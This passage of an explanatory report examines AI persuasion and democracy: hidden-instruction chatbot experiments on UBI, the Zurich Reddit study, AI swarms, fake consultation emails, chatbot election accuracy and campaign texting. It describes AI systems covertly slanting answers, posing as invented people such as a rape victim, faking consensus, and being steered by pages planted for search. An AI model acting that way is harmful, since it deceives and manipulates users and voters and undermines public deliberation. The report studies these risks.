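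Low exposure dilutes the average effect, because people who never saw an argument about UBI count in the average too. To correct for this, the researchers divided the average effect by the increase in exposure. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60 per cent partly because some mentions of UBI didn't argue the assigned side.) The calculation is:

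0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

Using unrounded figures, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 on people who received an argument because they were in the stealth group. The estimate assumes that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through those arguments.

If rarity explained the whole gap, these people would have moved by 0.36, as far as those who had the open conversation. The average across the stealth group would then have been about 0.18 (0.36 × 0.51), more than five times the actual figure. Most of the gap therefore arises at the second step, after the message has arrived.

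The obvious reason is that the message was short. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People who received any argument for the assigned side did so in nearly three conversations on average, so over eight weeks some of them may have read almost as much about UBI as the open conversation contained. But they read it in fragments, weeks apart, while trying to do something else. They also had no reason to answer, whereas in the open conversation the chatbot could respond to their objections.

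Participants who were likely to receive more persuasive fragments didn't change their opinions any more than those likely to receive fewer. The researchers ran each participant's earlier conversations through the stealth instruction to predict how many openings that person would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. This doesn't rule out a stronger effect from ten or twenty such conversations, because hardly anyone had that many.

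The effect may also have worn off between a remark and the survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the average shift was 0.099 standard deviations, and the corrected effect on those who received an argument was 0.14. When the researchers included openings from the previous seven days, the corrected effect fell to 0.087. Participants' behaviour determined who was in these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a passing remark having a modest effect that soon fades.

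### When the user raises the subject

A weak model or a badly written instruction could also have produced a small effect. To check the models, Velez and colleagues had them argue openly about UBI in a separate experiment. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, so both could persuade people.

During the first month, before the UBI experiment, the researchers checked whether a hidden instruction could change opinions about social media. They instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms and never reveal its aim, or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the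 instructions ended, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

In the pilot, the slant was as hidden as in the main experiment, but the conversation was certain to be about social media. The effect was about five times as large, and close to what Jakesch and colleagues found with slanted autocomplete suggestions. The researchers didn't preregister the pilot, meaning they hadn't published their analysis plan in advance, and participants discussed social media because they were paid to, not out of curiosity. Still, the result suggests that a company would gain more by slanting its answers to people who ask about a political subject than by slipping the subject into other conversations.

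That kind of slant is also more troubling for the formation of political will, because it reaches people while they are making up their minds. Someone who asks whether the town can afford a bus lane will read the whole answer, but may skip a remark about bus lanes at the end of a recipe.

### What would a campaign pay?

Reaching people through a chatbot is harder for a campaign than for the company that runs the chatbot, because the campaign has to find people and get them to talk. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate what this costs. They first compared chatbots with human persuasion in two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. In one, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college tuition for immigrants without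 legal status by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained after five weeks. It made no difference whether the chatbot called itself an AI or a human. In the other experiment, which covered three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

The researchers then estimated what it would cost to change one vote. For the video, they assumed that people forced to watch it before a YouTube clip pay far less attention than paid participants do. They asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent. One per cent of the 5-point effect is 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views. At $50 per thousand views, persuading one voter would cost $100.

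The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. If 5 per cent of these people change their minds for good, each lasting change of mind costs $74. Offering people a dollar for a conversation reduced that cost to $53, and recruiting them through the survey company Prolific reduced it to $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the article gives a range of $48 to $75.

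The chatbot's apparent cost advantage in these figures depends heavily on the assumptions. The researchers cut the video's effect to a hundredth but left the chatbot's at full strength. They acknowledge that this may favour the chatbot, since people recruited through Meta advertisements seemed less willing to engage than the paid participants. If the video instead keeps 14 per cent of its effect, the median expert's figure, it persuades about one viewer in 143 and the cost per voter falls to around $7. Advertising would then be far cheaper than the chatbot under any of the three recruitment methods.

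Reaching enough people is another obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain roughly 5,500 votes. Better models don't solve this problem, since the newer chatbots that beat a campaign video in the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues also talked to paid participants.

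Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuades people as well outside studies as it does in them. This lack of evidence is informative about campaigns, because their advertisements and results are largely public. It tells us less about the companies that run chatbots, because a successful hidden instruction to persuade users would leave few traces that anyone could count.

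Such a company doesn't have to buy attention, since its users come to it every day. The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows why this is less of an advantage than it seems. Users are paying attention to the task they came with, such as a tax form, rather than to any persuasion in the reply.

### Some users noticed

The stealth instruction was mild, but it still affected how people saw the chatbot. On five-point scales, the stealth group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend (0.13) or keep using it (0.14).

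These differences between averages are small and only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. People didn't trust the chatbot any less, and they sent about as many messages as the other groups. But the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so we can't tell from the number of messages whether unpaid users would have left. The consent form also mentioned that participants might come across persuasive material, which probably made them more watchful than ordinary customers.

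People recognised the open conversation as persuasion far more easily. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than a chat about autumn for trying to persuade them, compared with 0.13 for the stealth chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because arguing more forcefully or more often makes people more likely to notice and leave. Grok's behaviour in May 2025 was an extreme case. Slanted autocomplete suggestions don't fit the pattern as well, since they had a larger effect than the stealth chatbot and few writers noticed the slant. But in those experiments, as in the social media pilot, people were working on the same subject that the slant concerned.

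### What a determined company could do differently

Several features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. Opinions on UBI are unusually easy to move, and the researchers expect a smaller effect on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to talk to the chatbot, and they added the news story and the suggested questions when too few conversations turned to the economy. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in the three states overall.

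A company determined to change opinions could also do more than the researchers, who used only a system prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive by training them on how conversations had changed people's views, and a company could do the same with its own models. It could also have the chatbot draw on slanted sources when it searched the web. Its users might have used the chatbot for years instead of four weeks. The company could also push a general left-wing or right-wing slant instead of a single policy, which would let it influence users in many more conversations.

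Outsiders could find a general slant more easily. Any hidden instruction has to show up in what the chatbot writes, so auditors can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. In the researchers' own tests on 100 real opening messages, the chatbot with the stealth instruction mentioned UBI in 30 per cent of cases when it argued for the policy and 23 per cent when it argued against. An auditor who asked about jobs and money would soon have seen a pattern. An instruction that changed direction according to each user's opinions, as in this experiment, would be harder to catch because the auditor would have to pose as users with different views. If the instruction affected only answers about one local ballot measure, the auditor would also have to think of asking about that measure.

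### A ballot measure lost by 4,000 votes

Velez and colleagues note that even small effects could matter in a close election. Suppose a million people in a state vote on a basic income, and the measure fails by 502,000 to 498,000. It would have passed if just over 2,000 people had switched from no to yes.

Suppose also that 300,000 of the voters regularly use one company's chatbot, and that half of them initially oppose the measure. The company secretly instructs the chatbot to argue for it. If the experiment's central estimate of 1 percentage point applies to these 150,000 people, 1,500 of them change their vote and the measure still fails. But the confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. At the upper end, 5,550 people switch and the measure passes comfortably. At the lower end, the chatbot's arguments put people off and the measure loses another 2,400 votes.

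The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the company would change the result of a vote this close, but it does show that a much larger swing is unlikely. If the measure had failed by 20,000 votes, more than 10,000 people would have had to switch to reverse the result, and even the upper end of the interval is little more than half of that. The calculation may also overstate the company's influence, because it assumes that all 150,000 people use the chatbot as often as the paid participants did and see the same prompts to talk about the economy.

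If open conversations with each of those 150,000 voters produced a shift of 21 points that lasted until election day, they would change 31,500 votes. But the company would have to persuade 150,000 people to argue about basic income, and each of them could see what it was doing.

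## AI accounts posing as people in public discussion

The chatbot in the basic income experiment hid a political aim, but its users knew they were talking to a machine. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on a Reddit debating forum that looked like ordinary members. Language models wrote everything the accounts posted, and the forum's members did not know. The moderators disclosed the experiment to the forum's nearly four million members on 26 April 2025, after the researchers had informed them.

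The forum was r/changemyview, from which Dönmez and Falenska had taken their human comments. Members award deltas to comments that change their minds, which creates a public record of persuasion that most political discussion lacks.

### How the accounts worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unpublished draft, reports that a model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. A program then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models that wrote the reply received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received a profile of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

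The models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the winning reply was harmless. It usually appeared about 15 minutes after the post, so that it looked as if a person had taken the time to type it. All Things Considered (2025) reported that topics ranged from whether pit bulls are more aggressive to whether living with one's parents is an answer to the housing crisis, so many of the conversations were not about politics.

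According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), AI accounts posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that a prompt told the models not to lie about facts but let them make up a persona and past experiences. The instruction therefore treated an invented rape as part of a persona rather than as a lie.

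### Who earned the deltas?

The draft reports these results:

| Author of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a profile of the poster | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| Models with the post only | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2 to 3% |

Because the researchers assigned posts at random, the first three rows allow a fair comparison. The profile made almost no difference, which agrees with the small effect of personalization in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

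The comparison with people is weaker because the human members chose which posts to answer and often may not have tried very hard. The draft partly corrects for this by ranking the accounts against individual members with at least 30 comments. The personalized condition did better than 99 per cent of them, and better than 98 per cent of those with a long record of deltas. But these members' records came from the previous year and from posts they had chosen, whereas the AI accounts answered only posts that had passed a filter.

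The researchers also excluded every post that its author later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If unconvinced people deleted their posts more often, the rates in the table are too high. If the three conditions were about equal in size and none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the overall rate would fall to between 6 and 7 per cent, still about twice the human rate. That estimate is probably too low, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, about twice as many deltas as the table implies.

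A delta shows that someone found a comment persuasive enough to say so. The researchers did not survey the posters before or afterwards, so we don't know whether any change of opinion lasted a week. They also didn't test accounts that admitted to being an AI, or accounts that made the same arguments without an invented personal history. The experiment therefore can't show whether the deception made the comments more persuasive.

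According to the draft, no member said they suspected that an AI had written the comments. Reddit did somewhat better. The researchers disclosed 34 accounts, and according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, Reddit removed 21 of them, though the order of events is unclear.

### A warning, an apology and no publication

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university's ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the study's leader. It said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project yielded important insights and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they often help researchers who ask first.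 OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, so it did not need to deceive the forum's members.

Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then said the results would not be published. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers made a fuller apology and said they had permanently stopped using the data. Retraction Watch later learned that they had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee, which announced stricter reviews. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the profiling of users might have broken the law. Only the short draft remains, and outsiders have no data to check it against.

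### A nurse who doesn't exist

Suppose a language model posts this comment in an online discussion of Station Road: "I'm a night nurse at the hospital. Twice a week the number 12 gets stuck and I miss my connection." A resident who consults a chatbot can ask which company runs it and allow for a slant. Readers of this comment can't do the same because they don't know a model wrote it. If one of them asks which ward the nurse works on, the model will make up an answer.

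Her story also works as evidence. The strength of an argument about road space doesn't depend on who makes it, but a missed connection is evidence only if it happened. A model could have put the story together from things real nurses wrote, and the story might even be typical, but readers can't tell whether it is. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" reflects actual single Black parents or a mixture of stereotypes. In Habermas's terms, the account's claim to sincerity is false from the start, and there is no conduct outside the forum to check that claim against.

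Another commenter there replied that the effect comes from the words, and that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym. This is right about arguments that readers can check for themselves. Pseudonyms also protect people. A real nurse might lose her job for criticizing the hospital's transport plan under her own name, and dissidents and whistleblowers risk much more. But a nurse who writes under a pseudonym has really waited at the bus stop, and she is only one resident. So people can object to invented commenters without requiring real ones to give their names.

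It matters that she is one resident because people read such discussions partly to find out what others in town think. If one campaign runs thirty accounts, it misleads readers about local opinion, even if every argument the accounts make is sound. The Zurich experiment didn't test this effect, since it measured how well single comments persuaded the person who wrote the original post.

### When many people seem to agree

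Agreement can be good evidence. Suppose a resident has no idea whether the bus lane will shorten journeys and thinks that any commenter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Five commenters say that it will. If each has judged independently, the odds multiply:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6

Odds of 7.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 88 per cent. But if one operator wrote all five comments, the resident has reasoned correctly from a wrong count of opinions. The comments should count as one opinion at most, so she should be no more than 60 per cent sure.

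Experiments suggest that people respond to such counts, though the evidence on political questions is thin. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people discussed questions with several AI agents, and their opinions moved about 3.7 points further when a majority of the agents took the same side. The effect was apparently much weaker on normative questions (what ought to happen) than on informative ones. If that result holds, a false majority would change residents' beliefs about journey times more than their views of what is fair.

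In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents worked towards a common description over several rounds. People were more willing to adopt wording that was close to what the rest of the group had written, and less willing to adopt it from partners they thought were AI. This reluctance weakened when agents made up a large part of the group. Suspicion may therefore protect people least where false accounts are most numerous, although agreeing on a description is very different from agreeing on a policy such as a tax.

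*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) found no effect from a much simpler signal. The researchers gave awards, which appear as badges that every reader can see, to posts and comments on twelve non-political Reddit forums, using one account that looked human and another that was plainly a bot. Across 2,442 contributions, users who received an award didn't write more afterwards, and their later posts had no more impact on other users. A single badge is a weak imitation of popularity, and the researchers warn that users may be less resistant to programs that simulate human conversation.

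### From single accounts to swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes what a much more capable operation could do. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

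Such agents would join different communities, adopt the slang of each, put forward the same position in different ways and like one another's posts. Members would see what looked like independent agreement, perhaps even among people who normally disagree, and shift towards it because people take cues from their peers. Some of these real people would then spread the view themselves. Meanwhile, the agents could test different versions of the message and keep the ones that worked.

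Parts of this already exist. Models can write as consistent characters, and the members of r/changemyview didn't recognize them as AI. The article also cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed at the programs that collect training text for language models, so a false consensus could later appear in the answers of a chatbot that nobody instructed to take a side.

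The full sequence, from thousands of coordinated AI agents to a change in public opinion, is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional, and the best-known precedent is a reason not to assume a large effect. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which was run by people, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. That may be true, but AI agents would still have to reach people outside the small group that already follows such accounts.

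Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on African countries, that by October 2026 there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms of AI accounts operating on a large scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people provide local knowledge and strategy while models produce posts in volume, translate them and keep each account's persona consistent. They also note that journalists and officials use social media to gauge public feeling. In a country where about a third of people are online, a false majority on social media could mislead the government about the views of citizens who never saw the posts.

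Exposing fake accounts would also do damage. Once members know that some accounts are fake, they may stop believing a member who really is a nurse, and anyone can dismiss an opponent as a bot. After the Zurich experiment, Sarah Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether r/changemyview could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were talking to other people.

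### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

Officials who hold public consultations have to count and weigh the opinions they receive. In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality for about 17 million people in Southern California voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board's agenda items usually draw fewer than ten comments each. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules seven to five.

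Agency staff had grown suspicious because several messages came from one CiviClick address under different people's names, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff wrote to 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who answered, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

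At least three people's names appeared under opinions they hadn't sent, but three out of five is weak evidence about the other 20,000 messages. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share of false names could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. The sample wasn't random, because people who have never heard of an email may be more likely to reply to a question about it. It is also unclear whether AI wrote the messages. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign and says the firm approached more than half a million people from its database.

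Whether the emails decided the vote is equally hard to establish. Agency insiders told the newspaper that they almost certainly had an influence. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) recalls that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes, and that one who voted no said constituents were "ready to run him out of town". Two more votes in favour would have carried the rules. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments were opposed, and many of the roughly 250 people who attended the meeting complained about the cost. The board sent the rules back to a committee. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, as the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports. (The Sierra Club had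 supported the rules.)

An email that a model wrote is a different matter if the person named on it read it and meant it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a bill analysis that cites this case, notes that AI helps people comment who otherwise couldn't, including people with disabilities. It also mentions Objector, a British service that scans planning applications and drafts residents' objections in minutes. Objector's letters may state what their senders think, but as with petition signatures that a chatbot collects, a council can no longer judge from their number how much people care.

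### Astroturfing before language models

Astroturfing, or passing off paid opinion as a popular movement, doesn't require AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It got 22 million, and a New York attorney general's investigation found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* adds that a single college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million. The commission repealed the rule, as it had planned. The investigation ended years later with $4.4 million in penalties and repayments, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation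 Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

Sending comments in bulk was already almost free, since one student could send 7.7 million of them. But a program that fills in templates produces texts that resemble one another, and investigators can search for the resemblance. A campaign that wanted thirty invented residents to sound different, remember what they had said and answer a neighbour's objection used to need writers who worked for weeks. A language model does this for little money. Small models that run on ordinary computers can now write short political texts in character, although researchers haven't yet tested these models in a real campaign.

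The Southern California staff became suspicious because of a repeated address and a thank-you note to the wrong man. A model that checked each email before sending it would probably have caught both mistakes. The agency identified three emails as false by writing to 172 people named on them. A model could not have prevented that check, but 167 of the people contacted never answered.

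## Chatbots as advisers and campaigners in the 2026 US midterms

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives and a third of the Senate. Many also chose governors, judges and county officials and voted on ballot measures. These were the first midterm elections since the release of ChatGPT. Voters asked chatbots about the ballot, and some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so outsiders could also try to influence the answers by publishing pages for the chatbots to find.

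### Millions of voters, a small share of conversations

Three weeks before the election, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults. Eight per cent said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That is more than 20 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults.

Anthropic counted Claude conversations instead of people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from a single week and gives these shares for the United States:

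| What the conversation involved | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Breaking Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% |

The two smallest shares are rough estimates, since 0.01 per cent of 250,000 is only 25 conversations.

The survey and the conversation counts can both be right, because people use chatbots for so many other things. About half of American adults use them, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*. Suppose each of these 135 million people has ten conversations a week, and each of the 21 million who want election information has three conversations about it in the last eight weeks of the campaign:

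135 million × 10 × 8 = 10.8 billion conversations in all

21 million × 3 = 63 million conversations about the election, or about 0.6 per cent

The figures of ten and three are invented, but they show how 20 million voters can account for about half a per cent of conversations. If people asked every chatbot for voting recommendations as rarely as they asked Claude, 0.01 per cent would still be about a million requests. The rate may have been different for other chatbots, because Claude's users are not typical of all chatbot users. Free Systems acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows how many political conversations come from the same people.

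The shares also depend on what counts as political. Free Systems put politics at about 0.5 per cent of Claude's American conversations in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. That figure counts only conversations mainly about politics, whereas Anthropic's 5.75 per cent includes any that touched on politics or social issues.

On Election Day, about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections had grown roughly tenfold since the October analysis, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in political conversation. In the weeks before the 2024 vote, election-related activity had reached just over 1 per cent of use, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, though that figure also includes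 use through software that businesses build on Claude.

### What voters asked

Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. In Free Systems' data from the spring, nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation and only 3 per cent ended in advice or a recommendation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found the same pattern in 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 that users had agreed to release or had shared publicly. About 3.9 per cent were political, by a broad definition that included complaints to public agencies. In these, users asked for information or help with a text far more often than they stated an opinion.

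After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans' political messages to chatbots became more emotional and more extreme, though not much more frequent. Messages from other countries showed no comparable change.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October that some voters did want a chatbot's help with the decision itself. Anthropic found that these requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. That makes sense, because someone choosing between two candidates for county judge may know neither name and find no news coverage of them. One reader of the Free Systems article gave this reason for using chatbots in county council races.

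A chatbot's answer probably has more influence in such a race, as Lin and colleagues' experiments in three countries suggested. Another Free Systems reader added that people ask about subjects they are unsure of. If so, an answer they asked for may change their preferences more than the same information presented unasked by a researcher.

The small number of explicit requests for a recommendation is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot may settle a voter's choice without recommending anyone. For example, it could summarize two candidates' records by covering one candidate's sentencing decisions and the other's charity work.

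Two voters who ask about the same race may get different answers. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team at MIT, including the political scientist Adam Berinsky, is studying this variation. The team says it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but Berinsky warns voters not to treat chatbots as a neutral source.

### How often the answers were wrong

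The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, tested the default versions of six chatbots with 2,400 prompts about the election. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions in English were flawed. More than half of the flawed answers were incomplete or unclear. Outdated and inaccurate answers each made up about 6 per cent of all answers to these questions. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day after the actual date.

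OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 84 per cent, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark scored between 61 and 66 per cent. Cheaper models tended to give less complete answers, so people who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance. Answers in Spanish were also worse. Fifty-five per cent contained inaccurate or incomplete information, and Muse Spark's success rate fell below 40 per cent.

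Chatbots gave the least reliable help to people with little money or little English, who have the most to gain from free explanations of how to vote. This matters for Habermas's condition that everyone should have an equal voice.

The chatbots did better on loaded questions, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. They rebutted the premise in 91 per cent of their English answers and 89 per cent of their Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1 or 2 per cent.

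These error rates don't show whether voters would have been better off without chatbots. Yamil Velez, one of the researchers behind the basic income experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people should consider the alternative, since most voters won't spend hours at the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but that chatbots were becoming more accurate.

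### Chatbots against search engines

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 2,499 eligible voters in Britain, taken just after the general election of July 2024. Among those who used chatbots, 32 per cent said they had used them to look up current affairs or political issues, which is about 13 per cent of all eligible voters. The figure was lower when the researchers asked people where they had got political information over the previous four weeks. Nine per cent named chatbots, and 54 per cent named television.

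The researchers then ran a trial with 1,147 other people, who first rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of the topics, with the other two serving as a comparison. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to use GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest to use a search engine. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again.

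Both groups became better informed. On a seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users, while agreement with false ones fell by 0.18 and 0.10. In the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 (in the model's units, not points on the seven-point scale), and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20.

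"As effectively" slightly overstates these results. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the data are compatible with differences from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore be noticeably better or worse than search, although the trial makes it unlikely that they are much worse.

In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned on average. However, the persuasive chatbot argued for a side chosen at random. If it drew some people towards a true statement and pushed others away, the two effects would largely cancel out in the average. The result is therefore better evidence about average knowledge than about whether the chatbot persuaded anyone. It may not conflict with the large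 effects of persuasive chatbots in other experiments, one of which Kobi Hackenburg, a joint first author of this study, also led.

In the trial, doing research also moved people's political opinions somewhat towards progressive views, by about the same amount whether they used chatbots or search engines. Either the facts people found favoured those views, or both sources lean that way. Anyone worried about slanted chatbots therefore has some reason to worry about search results too.

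Luettgau and colleagues point out that they tested one country, four issues and short sessions, with chatbots that mostly did not search the web. Many search engines now put an AI summary above the links.

### When the candidate's chatbot texts back

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). His campaign still used chatbots to text voters, because he wanted people to feel that someone was listening to them. Republicans have adopted the technology faster than Democrats, according to experts cited in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026).

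A campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. A person usually writes and sends the first text, which might introduce the campaign and ask what the voter cares about. If the voter replies, the model continues the conversation. It can answer within 30 seconds in the voter's language and hold thousands of conversations a day. It also records what each voter says, which the campaign can use to shape later messages. Some campaigns use the model only to collect opinions, while others also use it to try to change them.

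Like a chatbot, a door-to-door volunteer works from a script and reports back to the campaign. The chatbot is easier to hold to account in one respect, because its replies are in writing and carry the candidate's name. But Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive groups, told NPR that chatbots can give false information, and that voters can lead them into saying "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice.

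Voters don't always know when a machine is writing to them. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that she can't tell who is sending them. As of July 2026, North Dakota and California required campaigns to disclose in the first message that a machine was writing, and New Jersey was considering a similar rule. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, said that a disclaimer would help but would defeat the purpose of the texts. In the tuition experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, calling the chatbot an AI did not make it less persuasive, but the researchers paid those participants to talk. A disclaimer might hurt a campaign more by stopping people from replying at all.

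Evidence that the texts work comes mostly from companies that sell them, and it is about replies, not votes. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. He also said 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. Both figures can be true if the firm texted many people several times or doesn't count replies such as "stop" as conversations.

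CBS News reports that early research suggests AI texting can work. As a rough estimate, if 5 per cent of 25,000 conversations changed a mind for good, that would be 1,250 people across all the firm's campaigns. Chen and colleagues assumed the same rate when they estimated the cost of chatbot persuasion. The rate is generous, since it comes from paid participants. However, 10 to 20 per cent of the people who replied to Vector's texts exchanged ten or more messages, and some of them may have been easier to persuade than the average study participant.

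### Pages written for chatbots

When a chatbot searches the web, it sends a query to a search engine and receives text from some of the pages that come back. The model then writes its answer with that text as part of its input. Someone can therefore change the answer with a page that the search is likely to find, without access to the model or its system prompt.

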